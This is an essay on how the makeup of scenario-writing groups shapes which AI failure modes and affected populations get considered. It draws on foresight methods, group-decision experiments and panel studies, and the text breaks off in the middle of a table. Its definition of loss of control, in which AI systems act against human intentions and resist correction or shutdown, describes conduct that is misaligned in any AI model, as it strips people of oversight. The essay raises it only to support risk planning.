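# How the makeup of scenario-writing groups shapes which AI futures get imagined and planned for

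## What is a scenario, and where do its writers' backgrounds enter it?

A small research group led by a former OpenAI researcher released AI 2027 in 2025. In Semafor's summary of the scenario, humanity does not survive if AI progress continues unchecked. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank with staff who have done foresight work in the EU, wrote five stories. In one of them, "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and ends up doing useful but narrow jobs.

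A scenario is a step-by-step story of how the future could unfold from the present, which people use to think or plan. In *The Field of Scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo trace the method to US military planning in the 1950s, notably to Herman Kahn's circle at the RAND Corporation, and from there to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Governments, companies and research groups now use it to prepare for advanced AI. They don't rehearse for a danger that appears in none of their scenarios, so it matters who decides what the scenarios contain. The people who decide this are the scenario group, made up of the authors, the workshop members, the reviewers and the body that commissions the work.

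A forecast, unlike a scenario, states how likely a defined event is or when it will happen. Most forecasts aim at a likely outcome, while any one scenario may be improbable, according to OTexts' textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares AI scenarios with defence planning, where officials argue over the odds of a crisis around Taiwan but prepare for one anyway. For a planning scenario, leaving out something the planners needed is a more serious fault than turning out wrong.

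A scenario can leave out two kinds of things, failure modes and affected populations. A failure mode is a distinct way an AI system, or the institutions around it, can go wrong and cause harm. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. An affected population is a group of people who would bear the harm, whether or not they use the system. If hospital software ranks emergency patients wrongly, the wrong ranking is the failure mode and the patients are an affected population, even though they never use the software. The coverage of a set of scenarios is the share of a stated list of failure modes or affected populations that the set includes.

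Low coverage can reflect either a scope choice or a blind spot. A scope choice is a deliberate omission of something outside the group's question. A blind spot is a failure mode or affected population that the group left out without deciding to. A group writing about AI in warfare may reasonably choose to leave out schools, but if it forgets the civilians who live beside the bases, that is a blind spot. The two can look identical in the finished scenarios, so telling them apart usually requires a statement of scope or some record of the discussion.

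### One word, several traditions

Even specialists don't agree on what "scenario" means. Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006) note in *Scenario types and techniques* that the word can refer to a future state of affairs or to the developments that lead there, and that Kahn would not have called predictions scenarios. Spaniol and Rowland, quoted in Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, define the term more strictly. They say scenarios exist in sets, as meaningful alternatives to one another, which would exclude a lone storyline.

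Computing researchers have their own names for scenario methods. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) screened 555 records, nearly all from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, and kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Those papers used six names for the method, most often "speculative design" (the main term in 33 papers) and "scenario-based" (19 papers).

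The name a paper uses for its method is partly related to its purpose. Twelve of the papers set out to let marginalised groups imagine technology futures. These groups included Black and Indigenous communities, disabled people and Iraqi refugees in Australia. Eleven of those twelve papers used the term "speculative design". Of the ten papers that looked for threats and risks, five used "scenario-based" and four used "speculative design". Barnett and colleagues warn that researchers can stay within one body of work and miss the rest. A government planner who searches only for "scenario planning" could easily miss stories by the people least likely to attend a planning workshop. The review cannot show how often that happens, because its search terms did not include "scenario planning".

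### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, either along the most likely path or after some specified event. AI 2027 is predictive because its writers offered it as their best guess. Exploratory scenarios address what can happen. Some vary only the forces outside the user's control, and others also vary the user's own decisions. The five CFG stories about AI are exploratory, and CFG arranges them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is.

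Normative scenarios start from a target and work out how to reach it, either by adjusting present arrangements or by replacing them where they stand in the way. In *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, calls the story a recommendation and not a prediction, so one group can write in more than one mode. Goeminne and Mutombo point out that many scenarios also mix the modes.

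An omission means something different in each kind of scenario. A predictive story follows one path, so it has to leave out most failure modes. A reader can infer little from their absence, except perhaps that the writers thought other things were likelier or more important to the main line. A critic who faults the story for an omission has to argue that the missing matter would have changed its course, for example that harm to some group of workers would have led to strikes or a law that slowed development.

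Exploratory sets need broader coverage, because they are meant to span a wide range of developments and planners use them to look for policies that hold up across that range. A failure mode that appears in none of the stories is therefore a gap in the set. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) name two common defects of such sets. Either all the stories stay close to business as usual, or the set mixes cautious and extreme stories arbitrarily. However, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) concedes in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) that there are always more scenarios than an exercise can reasonably include. A sensible standard is probably that the set should contain the kinds of harm that would call for different preparations, rather than every specific harm.

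The most important people to include in a normative scenario are those who would lose from the plan. If writers leave them out, the story also misses their losses and their likely resistance. GO-Science suggests that groups drawing up a vision ask who will win and who will lose from the change.

### A scenario workshop, step by step

The usual exploratory method is a workshop, for which GO-Science publishes worksheets with almost minute-by-minute timings. Suppose a health ministry runs one on AI in hospitals.

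The group, or more often whoever commissioned it, first chooses a scoping question. In GO-Science's example, a project on the future of the car is likely to miss changes that a project on the future of mobility would catch. A question about hospitals leaves out care at home, where relatives do much of the work. The choice depends on values as well as knowledge, since a ministry worried about budgets and a patients' association would ask different questions. The facilitator keeps the question on display and it frames every later exercise, so a member who joins afterwards has little chance to reopen it.

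*Listing driving forces.* The group next lists drivers, the forces that could change the matter in question. In GO-Science's worksheet *Driver Mapping* (2024), groups of four to ten people spend 30 to 45 minutes writing one driver on each sticky note, prompted by headings such as political, economic and technological. Criticism isn't allowed, so at this stage members can add drivers but hardly remove any. A nurse might write that tired staff stop checking the software's advice, and a security engineer that attackers alter its data. If neither is in the room, both notes may be missing. GO-Science warns that participants may not have met a wide enough range of drivers, and recommends bringing in outside experts or a list researched in advance. Drivers can also come from a Delphi, a survey of a chosen panel in several anonymous rounds, with the group's answers fed back between rounds, though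 someone has to choose that panel too.

*Ranking the uncertainties.* Members now place each note on a grid by how important the driver is and how certain its outcome is. Each group marks the three to five drivers it thinks matter most. Only drivers that are both important and uncertain become material for scenarios; GO-Science advises groups to "park" those that are certain and less important. Importance depends on what members value, and certainty on what they believe. If everyone is sure that doctors will catch the software's errors, the group won't count unchecked error as an uncertainty and will drop it, even though somebody wrote it down earlier.

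*Choosing two axes.* The worksheet *Scenarios* (2024) calls for at least ten uncertainties, each restated as a line between two opposite outcomes. Members divide the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most significant one in each. Ten lines split evenly give 25 possible pairs, and the vote keeps one. Less is lost when a group merges related lines into a broader axis, as GO-Science did in a project on reaching net zero emissions when it combined social cohesion with trust in institutions. Any member can add a danger to the list, but it takes a majority to make it an axis. A lone nurse or patient can therefore contribute a good deal in the first hour and have most of it dropped by the third.

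The two axes make four quadrants, and members spend about 15 minutes on each, filling in details of life in that future using prompts on topics such as work, education, politics and the environment. A member can bring back a driver that lost the vote by adding it as a detail, if they remember it and know enough to make it concrete. For example, one person who knows how migrants use a hospital can include migrants in all four futures. Whoever writes up the narratives after the workshop decides what to do with these notes. The worksheet then has an optional step of identifying stakeholders and asking what each future means for them, although elsewhere in the toolkit GO-Science recommends thinking about affected people when choosing participants.

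Finally, officials test each policy against every scenario and judge whether it is robust, redundant or in need of change. They need not have helped write the scenarios, and the instructions forbid them to alter a scenario to make a policy look better. That rule is sound, but it also leaves earlier omissions uncorrected. Officials can judge the ministry's plan robust in all four scenarios without anyone having asked how it would cope with a failure mode that none of them includes. Officials who know the wards may notice the omission, but the procedure gives them no obvious place to report it.

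Any group will lose material this way. *Polyscene* (2026) makes the general point that workshops consider few factors and produce three to five narratives, so some futures never get explored, and that the evidence on whether the method counters its users' biases is mixed. The group's makeup affects which futures are left out. Authors who write without a workshop face the same decisions, but they usually leave no sticky notes or vote counts for outsiders to inspect. Yet Goeminne and Mutombo list choosing the team as a step that only some versions of the procedure add.

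### What "who is in the group" can mean

Composition is the general term for who is in a scenario group, and it has several dimensions that need not vary together.

Expertise is the most obvious part of a writer's background, and it most directly affects the list of drivers. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting draws on a narrow set of disciplines, and suggest that historians of technology, cognitive scientists and econometricians could expose blind spots. Employers matter at the framing stage, where an organisation may prefer some questions to others. The same review recommends that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A member's country affects what seems too certain to mention. GO-Science gives the example of round-the-clock electricity, which people can assume in the UK but not in many other places. Members who differ in age, sex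 or other demographic traits may have experiences that the rest of the group lacks. Members' values determine what they count as harm. Some people see "cutting red tape" as efficiency, while others see it as the loss of a safeguard.

Researchers who study groups distinguish surface-level diversity (visible or recorded traits such as age, sex, nationality and profession) from deep-level diversity (values, beliefs and ways of thinking). Surface-level traits are easy to count but are an unreliable guide to deep-level ones. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. This is evidence against the idea that colleagues all think alike, but they could still share a blind spot, because people can disagree fiercely about the odds of each danger on a list and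 all overlook the same one that is not on it.

The hardest dimension to observe is cognitive style, a person's preferred way of taking in and processing information. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring Individual Differences in Scenario Planning Workshops*, work out how it might affect each stage of scenario planning. They use the categories behind the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, which separate people who attend to concrete facts ("sensing") from those who look for patterns and possibilities ("intuition"), and people who decide by logic ("thinking") from those who decide by values ("feeling"). On their account, sensing types add detail and precision but are frustrated by open-ended, long-range steps such as listing uncertainties, which intuitive types enjoy. People who combine intuition with feeling press for stories about human and social matters, while those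 who combine sensing with thinking tend towards narrow economic criteria. If this is right, a group of sensing-thinking types could neglect affected populations whatever its mix of nationalities.

Franco and colleagues offer six propositions for others to test but report no test results. Not all of the propositions favour mixed groups. Two predict that groups made up entirely of intuitive people will engage better with the workshop than groups of sensing people, and will feel more committed and satisfied. Others concern training to help mixed groups work together. Myers-Briggs, the instrument used to measure these types, is also disputed. Crawford leaves it out of a typology of scenario projects because support for it has weakened, citing a review by Gardner and Martinko that Franco and colleagues cite in its favour. Even if tests confirmed all six propositions, they would not show which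 dangers or people a group leaves out, because none of the propositions addresses this.

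## How can a group overlook a future without noticing?

Research on judgement and group discussion points to four ways a group can overlook a danger. People fail to notice that a list is incomplete, groups spend their time discussing facts that every member already knows, majorities dismiss what sounds implausible to them, and experts rate the futures they want as more likely. Most of the experiments involved cars, election candidates or job applicants rather than scenarios, so applying the results to scenario writing takes some care.

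### Missing branches

To work out how a system could fail, an engineer may draw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible problems into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of students saw this version, and two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw. The researchers told all the groups that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

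Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". If students who couldn't see the first three branches had noticed the gap, they would have put about 46.8%, the sum of those four shares, under "all other problems". They put 14.0% there and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

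| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The missing branches covered problems most drivers know about, such as flat batteries and empty tanks. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. An incomplete set of scenarios might similarly make the total danger look smaller.

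The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. They did a little better than that description suggests, moving about 41% of the missing share into "other", against 16% for students with the same pruned tree. The comparison is rough because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later experiment on experts and lay people, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

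Some of this error may not come from forgetting. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three explanations. Unlisted causes may not come to mind (availability). Readers may be unsure where a cause belongs (ambiguity), and put a bad spark plug under "engine" when the ignition branch is gone, in which case they haven't overlooked it. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

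The students were also judging somebody else's list, whereas a scenario group writes its own. The experiment therefore applies best to reviewers and to officials who test policies against a finished set of scenarios. Warning them that the scenarios are not exhaustive will probably help little, since the students had a similar warning. The experiment also applies to a group that starts from a list of drivers researched in advance, as GO-Science recommends, because such a list may make what it omits harder to notice.

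None of these experiments varied the makeup of a group. They are linked to composition by availability, the tendency to judge an event likely when examples are easy to recall or imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite research by Kates on flood plains, where the worst recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers worried about. Managers who had experienced different floods would presumably have had a different limit. People who have never met can also overlook the same things if they get their information from the same sources. When students and members of a civic league estimated how many Americans died of each of 41 causes, their answers correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths that two newspapers had reported.

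Experts miss some outcomes because the causes lie outside their field. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which made people feel safe enough to build on flood plains. Floods became rarer, but each one did so much more damage that average yearly losses rose. Someone who knew how people choose where to build might have predicted this, but knowledge of hydraulic engineering alone would not have been enough.

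### What everyone already knows

A group can fail to use knowledge that its members already have. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people are judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person sees two incriminating facts against one exonerating fact and leans towards guilty, so they vote to convict. If they shared everything they knew, they would find three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best answer appears only when people pool the facts that each of them alone knows.

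The classic experiment is in Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). University students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to each rival's four, and all three had four bad points. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, divided so that the group together had all eight. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked.

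Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose members each had only part of it. Among students with divided information, support for A fell after discussion, from 25% to 20% in one set and from 21% to 17% in another. Memory tests showed that discussion had mainly reminded students of the winning option's good points, most of which everybody had read beforehand.

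Part of the explanation is chance. A fact that more people know is more likely to come up, because any of them can mention it. If each person who knows a fact has, say, a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members of a group know will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to bring up whatever supports the option they already prefer. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that people also repeat shared arguments more often.

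Disagreement didn't help either. Stasser and Titus gave some groups information meant to split members between A's two rivals, expecting the conflict to bring out more of the facts. Of those groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose members leaned towards the same rival, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Later research has mostly confirmed the basic result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. It also reports that larger groups typically talk longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on shared information, but don't necessarily bring up more of what only one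 member knows.

Researchers disagree about exactly what goes wrong. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to identify which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise conclude that the problem is too little pooling overall rather than a bias towards shared facts. If they are right, a facilitator who cuts short the discussion of shared facts would gain nothing unless the group discussed unshared facts instead.

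Some evidence also favours close-knit groups. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify a suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but when the critical clues were divided among members, the best groups were those whose members all knew one another and those made up of two acquaintances and a stranger. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. A panel of outsiders meeting for the first time might therefore hold more knowledge than a team of colleagues but use less of it. The success of the groups with one stranger suggests, however, that a team can take in a newcomer and still share information.

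Unlike these tasks, a scenario workshop such as the hospital one has no correct answer, and members write their notes before anyone argues. Unshared knowledge is therefore more likely to go unused later, during the ranking, when most people can discuss only the notes they recognise.

It isn't clear that giving language models part of the work avoids this problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts the hidden-profile task for groups of AI agents, using problems that one agent can solve when it has all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) reports that such groups fail in many of the same ways as human groups, and that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

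### What sounds implausible to most members

Even if the person with the rare knowledge speaks up, the rest of the group may still find the idea far-fetched. Organisations usually want plausible scenarios, and in a workshop the members decide what is plausible. If a security engineer describes a kind of attack on the hospital's data that nobody else has seen, the others may politely move on. If the group then chooses the axes by majority vote, the scenarios could leave out the attack because most members have no experience of it.

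The evidence for this is indirect, because the closest experiments concern choices between candidates. Stasser and Titus compared each group's decision with its members' initial preferences. In 25 groups, three members favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another, and the lone member's candidate never won. In 40 groups, nobody initially favoured a particular candidate, and that candidate won once. Seven groups chose candidate A even though the information was divided among their members, but in all seven, by chance, at least two members had supported him from the start. Perhaps a second person who finds an idea credible makes a large difference, though seven groups are too few to settle it. Unlike a group electing a president, a scenario group can also keep a minority's idea as one of four futures.

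A dissenter may present every relevant fact to a group and still persuade nobody. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates, then had them read a discussion containing all the facts instead of joining a live group. The participants hardly ever found the best candidate. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to evaluate new information in line with the preference they already hold.

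A Delphi survey removes the pressure of a face-to-face majority, but it can still lose dissenters. Belton, Wright and colleagues note in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that when many panellists drop out between rounds, those with dissenting views are more likely to leave. Some of the apparent growth in agreement may then come from dissenters leaving.

This filter is often useful. Many strange suggestions are wrong, and officials couldn't plan with a set of scenarios that included them all. Raising remote dangers can also do harm. Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers on recombinant DNA publicised hypothetical risks of contamination, then soon regretted it as the public lost sight of how hypothetical those risks were. The blind spot arises when a group moves on without replying to an idea or writing it down, rather than arguing about it and deciding to reject it.

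### Futures that experts want

People's hopes also affect their estimates. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The gap shrank over successive rounds but didn't always disappear.

Some of that gap could reflect realism. People work to bring about what they want, so desirable developments may be more likely than neutral ones, and comparing the two can't rule that out. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* gives a more specific reason to suspect error. In technology Delphi surveys from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, people who rated themselves as top experts tended to be too optimistic. Tichy concludes that this happens because they are involved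 in the field and underestimate how hard it is to put a technology into practice and get people to adopt it. Tichy still considers self-rating an appropriate way to select experts, so the finding is not a reason to exclude them.

Both papers concern probabilities, and giving a future a low probability is different from leaving it out. In a scenario workshop, however, the first can lead to the second if an optimistic software developer persuades the group to list safety among the certainties.

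A panel's composition matters because its members' hopes can offset one another. If half the panel wants a technology to spread quickly and half dreads it, their errors will partly cancel in the average. Ecken and colleagues are most worried about panels whose members share a strong desire for the same outcome, because their errors then don't cancel. They propose measuring the bias afterwards and reporting it alongside the results. This helps with the developments on the questionnaire but can't reveal any that were left off it.

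### A small model of who finds what

A simple model shows how much the choice of members could matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose each of n members independently thinks of a particular failure mode with probability p. One member misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The group therefore finds it with probability

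1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member independently has a 1% chance of thinking of a danger, as might be the case when it is far from everyone's daily work, a group of ten will find it 9.6% of the time and a group of twenty 18.2% of the time. Replacing one of the ten with someone who has a 30% chance, perhaps a night nurse who has seen something like it happen, raises the group's chance to 1 − (0.99^9 × 0.7), or 36.1%. It would take 45 of the original members to do as well.

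But suppose the group records the nurse's point only 30% of the times she raises it. Her effective probability falls from 0.3 to 0.09, and the group's chance drops to 16.9%, slightly below that of twenty similar members. The group loses nearly three quarters of the gain from inviting her. So inviting someone different can help as little as adding more similar people if the group usually ignores what she says.

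The model's most important assumption is that whether one member thinks of the danger has no bearing on whether another does. Engineers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama made a similar assumption about five emergency cooling systems. As Slovic and colleagues recount, the systems' cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Colleagues who share a training and a reading list may similarly fail together. In the extreme case, where either all ten think of the danger or none does, the group finds it 1% of the time, no more often than one person alone. With nine such colleagues and an independent nurse whom the group always heeds, the chance rises to 30.7%. Shared background therefore strengthens the case for including the nurse. Conversation can also help members think of the danger, when one person's remark prompts a thought that nobody would have had alone, and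 the formula then underestimates the group's chance of finding it.

The model also covers only one failure mode, and replacing a member could make the group worse at finding others. If each insider thinks of a particular danger with probability 0.1 and the nurse never does, replacing an insider with her lowers the group's chance of finding it from 65.1% to 61.3%. The loss is small because the nine remaining insiders have much the same knowledge. If the departing member were the only one who understood how the software worked, the loss could be as large as the gain in the first example. Rare knowledge therefore adds more to the group's chances than shared knowledge does, whether an insider or an outsider has it.

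Organisers can't measure p in advance for a danger that nobody has thought of. They can only guess it from where people have worked and what they have lived through, and finding out how good those guesses are requires comparing real panels.

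## Does a different panel produce different results?

Foresight researchers have compared real panels several times, mostly on energy, transport and business. *Is diversity in Delphi panelist groups useful?* (Hussler, Muller and Rondé, 2011) compared experts' and laypeople's judgments about the future of nuclear energy in France. Diversity could be useful in at least three senses. Suppose a health ministry adds patients to its panel on AI in hospitals. The patients might rate dangers already on the list differently, scoring privacy breaches as more serious than the doctors do, for example. They might raise different items, such as software that can't follow their accents. Or they might make the panel's forecasts more accurate, which nobody can check until the forecast date has passed.

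Evidence for one of these effects doesn't establish the others. A panel can rate every item differently without adding any, and one that adds ten items may forecast no better. Most of the comparisons, including the one by Hussler and colleagues, concern ratings, so they can't directly reveal a blind spot.

### Different ratings of the same items

The most detailed figures come from nuclear power. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys in which 67 experts estimated what it would cost to build reactors in 2030. Harvard surveyed 25 experts in the US, an Italian research foundation surveyed 30 in the EU, and Carnegie Mellon University questioned 12 at a meeting. The experts gave low, middle and high estimates for several types of reactor, and most did so for several levels of public research spending.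 Their 393 middle estimates ranged from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt.

Academics were the most optimistic about costs. With country, reactor type and research spending held constant, experts in public institutions expected costs about 14% higher than academics, and industry experts about 32% higher. These percentages are approximations from a logarithmic model, and the exact figures from the main model are 15% and 37%. Experts in the US expected costs about 22% lower than those in the EU. Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest that academics think less about the costs of labour, licensing and permits, and that Europeans had more recent experience of nuclear projects going over budget. When seventeen of the experts discussed their reasons at a workshop, only a few changed their estimates, and only slightly.

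A government that consulted only academics would therefore have planned for cheaper reactors than one that consulted only companies. But an expert's employer was a weak predictor of their estimate. Employer, country, reactor type and research spending together explained about 23% of the variation in the estimates, and allowing for differences between individual experts raised this to 62%. Much of the disagreement was between experts with similar jobs and nationalities.

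By contrast, neither employer nor nationality affected experts' central estimates of future solar panel costs in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions*, which pooled five studies with 65 experts in all. Experts who answered in person were more optimistic than those who answered online, so the way researchers asked the question mattered more than the experts' employer or nationality. Perhaps people in the solar industry and in universities watch the same published prices, whereas few people have recent experience of building nuclear reactors.

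Förster and von der Gracht (2014), in *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight*, compared a panel of company insiders with a panel of outsiders. They found several statistically significant differences between the panels' evaluations, and argue that whom a company should consult depends on its strategic purpose. Statistical significance means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large or that either panel was right.

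Panellists' values may matter as much as their expertise. *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection* (Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht, 2014) reports on a Policy Delphi, a type of Delphi survey designed to bring out opposing views, about multimodal mobility (travel that combines several forms of transport). Panellists' values significantly affected how strongly they tended to choose the extreme ends of the answer scale, while expertise mattered mainly in combination with other traits. Age also changed the relationship between environmental values and the way people answered. Most earlier Policy Delphis had selected panellists chiefly for their expertise, so their organisers may have overlooked a trait that shaped the results.

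Mixing two groups may also change the answers each gives. In *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives*, Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022) set up three online panels on maternal and child health, one with 60 professionals, one with 60 patients (pregnant women and recent mothers) and one with 30 of each. Everyone rated the seriousness of the same 11 health outcomes from 0 to 100, discussed their panel's results anonymously and then rated the outcomes again. Participants changed 55% of their ratings. One hypothesis the researchers offer for others to test is that patients revise their answers more in mixed panels, while professionals revise theirs more among other professionals. If the same is true of scenario work, patients who join a hospital panel may change their own minds more often than they change the doctors'. An organiser could preserve the patients'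 original views by recording their first answers.

### Different items raised

Only one of these comparisons let the panels write their own lists and then compared them. In *A modified Delphi method to elicit and compare perceptions of industry trends*, Egfjord and Sund (2020) studied a large Nordic insurance company that had set up an innovation department in 2016. They asked three groups which current and future trends would significantly affect the industry. Thirteen people from the innovation department named 58 trends, eight managers from the core business named 42, and eleven outsiders, such as competitors and consultants, named 57. These totals mostly reflect group size, since each group named roughly four and a half to five trends per person.

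The content differed more. Members of each group scored their own group's list from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 trends that averaged above 4. When they sorted these into themes, only two appeared on all three shortlists: self-driving vehicles, and the use of technology to assess and price each customer's risk individually. Cybercrime and how climate change will alter the damage customers suffer appeared only on the innovators' shortlist, while outdated IT systems and falling earnings from traditional premiums appeared only on the core managers'. The innovators shared just one other theme with the core managers, who worked for the same company, and two with the outsiders.

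Of all the comparisons, this one comes closest to measuring blind spots, but it has weaknesses. Egfjord and Sund compared shortlists, so a theme missing from one shortlist may have been on that group's original list but scored too low to be shortlisted. The scoring groups were also very small. There were only six core managers, so if one had lowered a trend's score from 5 to 2, its average would have fallen by half a point, enough to remove any one of 11 of the 13 trends on their shortlist.

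A more basic problem is that the study had only one panel of each kind. Two panels of innovators might also have produced different lists, because they were different people. To separate the effect of composition from this variation, a researcher would need at least two panels of each kind and would have to show that lists differ more between kinds than within them. The panels also listed trends that mattered to an insurer, whereas a study of AI scenarios would have to count failure modes and affected populations.

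### Accuracy and team performance

These studies don't show which panel was right. The nuclear experts, for instance, were estimating costs for 2030. But there is reason to expect a varied panel to do well at estimating a number. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, notes that earlier research found that diversity mattered more than individual ability in such tasks. For difficult technical or mathematical problems, ability tended to matter more.

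The advantage in estimating numbers comes from averaging, as described by a formula known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the panel's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose one expert expects a reactor to cost $4,000 per kilowatt, another expects $6,000, and it actually costs $5,500. The experts are off by $1,500 and $500, and the panel's average estimate of $5,000 is off by $500. In thousands of dollars, the experts' squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Subtracting the variance of their estimates, which is 1, gives the panel's squared error of 0.25.

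More disagreement doesn't always make a panel more accurate. If the first expert had guessed zero, the variance would have risen to 9, but the panel's average would have been off by $2,500. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability and diversity have unequal roles in the formula. The formula also applies only to quantities the panel has estimated, so it can't correct for a danger that nobody listed.

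Research on workplace teams is far more extensive, though it measures many kinds of performance rather than foresight in particular. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is a registered meta-analysis, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before systematic data collection began. It pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports and found that more diverse teams performed better on average, but by very little. A preprint of the study, *Diversity and Team Performance*, gives an overall correlation of 0.024, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about 0.06% of the variation in performance. The correlations were 0.014 for demographic diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity and 0.042 for job-related diversity, such as differences in function or length of service.

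Results varied widely around these averages, and in some teams diversity was associated with noticeably worse performance. The correlation was higher for creativity and innovation (0.056) than for other outcomes (0.020). It was lower in countries where people accept larger differences in power, as one would expect if outsiders' knowledge helps only when the group listens to them. Diversity of values was not significantly linked to performance. Wallrich and colleagues also cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, which found that diversity in personality, values and culture was linked to more conflict but not to performance.

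These results give little support to the claim that a diverse scenario group will do better work in general. They don't show whether it would have fewer blind spots, because the reports didn't measure what teams overlooked. Top management teams supplied 43% of the data, and a common measure of their performance was the company's financial results. A management team can raise profits without considering whom its products harm. In the meta-analysis, cognitive diversity also mostly meant differences in educational level and degree subject, which are rough guides to how people think.

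### The theorem that diversity beats ability

Supporters of mixed groups often cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they conclude that a randomly selected team can outperform a team of the best individual performers. They reason that the best performers in a large pool tend to be similar, so a team of them has less variety to draw on.

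The theorem concerns a group searching for the best of a finite number of solutions. A "problem solver" is a rule that takes any starting solution and returns another, or the same one. Solvers take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, until none of them can make any further improvement. The main premises are:

- All the solvers value solutions in the same way, and exactly one solution is best.
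- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- From any solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can make an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are numbers N and N₁ for which a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group of the N₁ best individual solvers from a random draw of N.

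An example from Romaniega shows how this works. A plan has four possible drafts, a to d, and d is the best. The table shows where each of three solvers stops when starting from each draft.

| Starting draft | Value of draft | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
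| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

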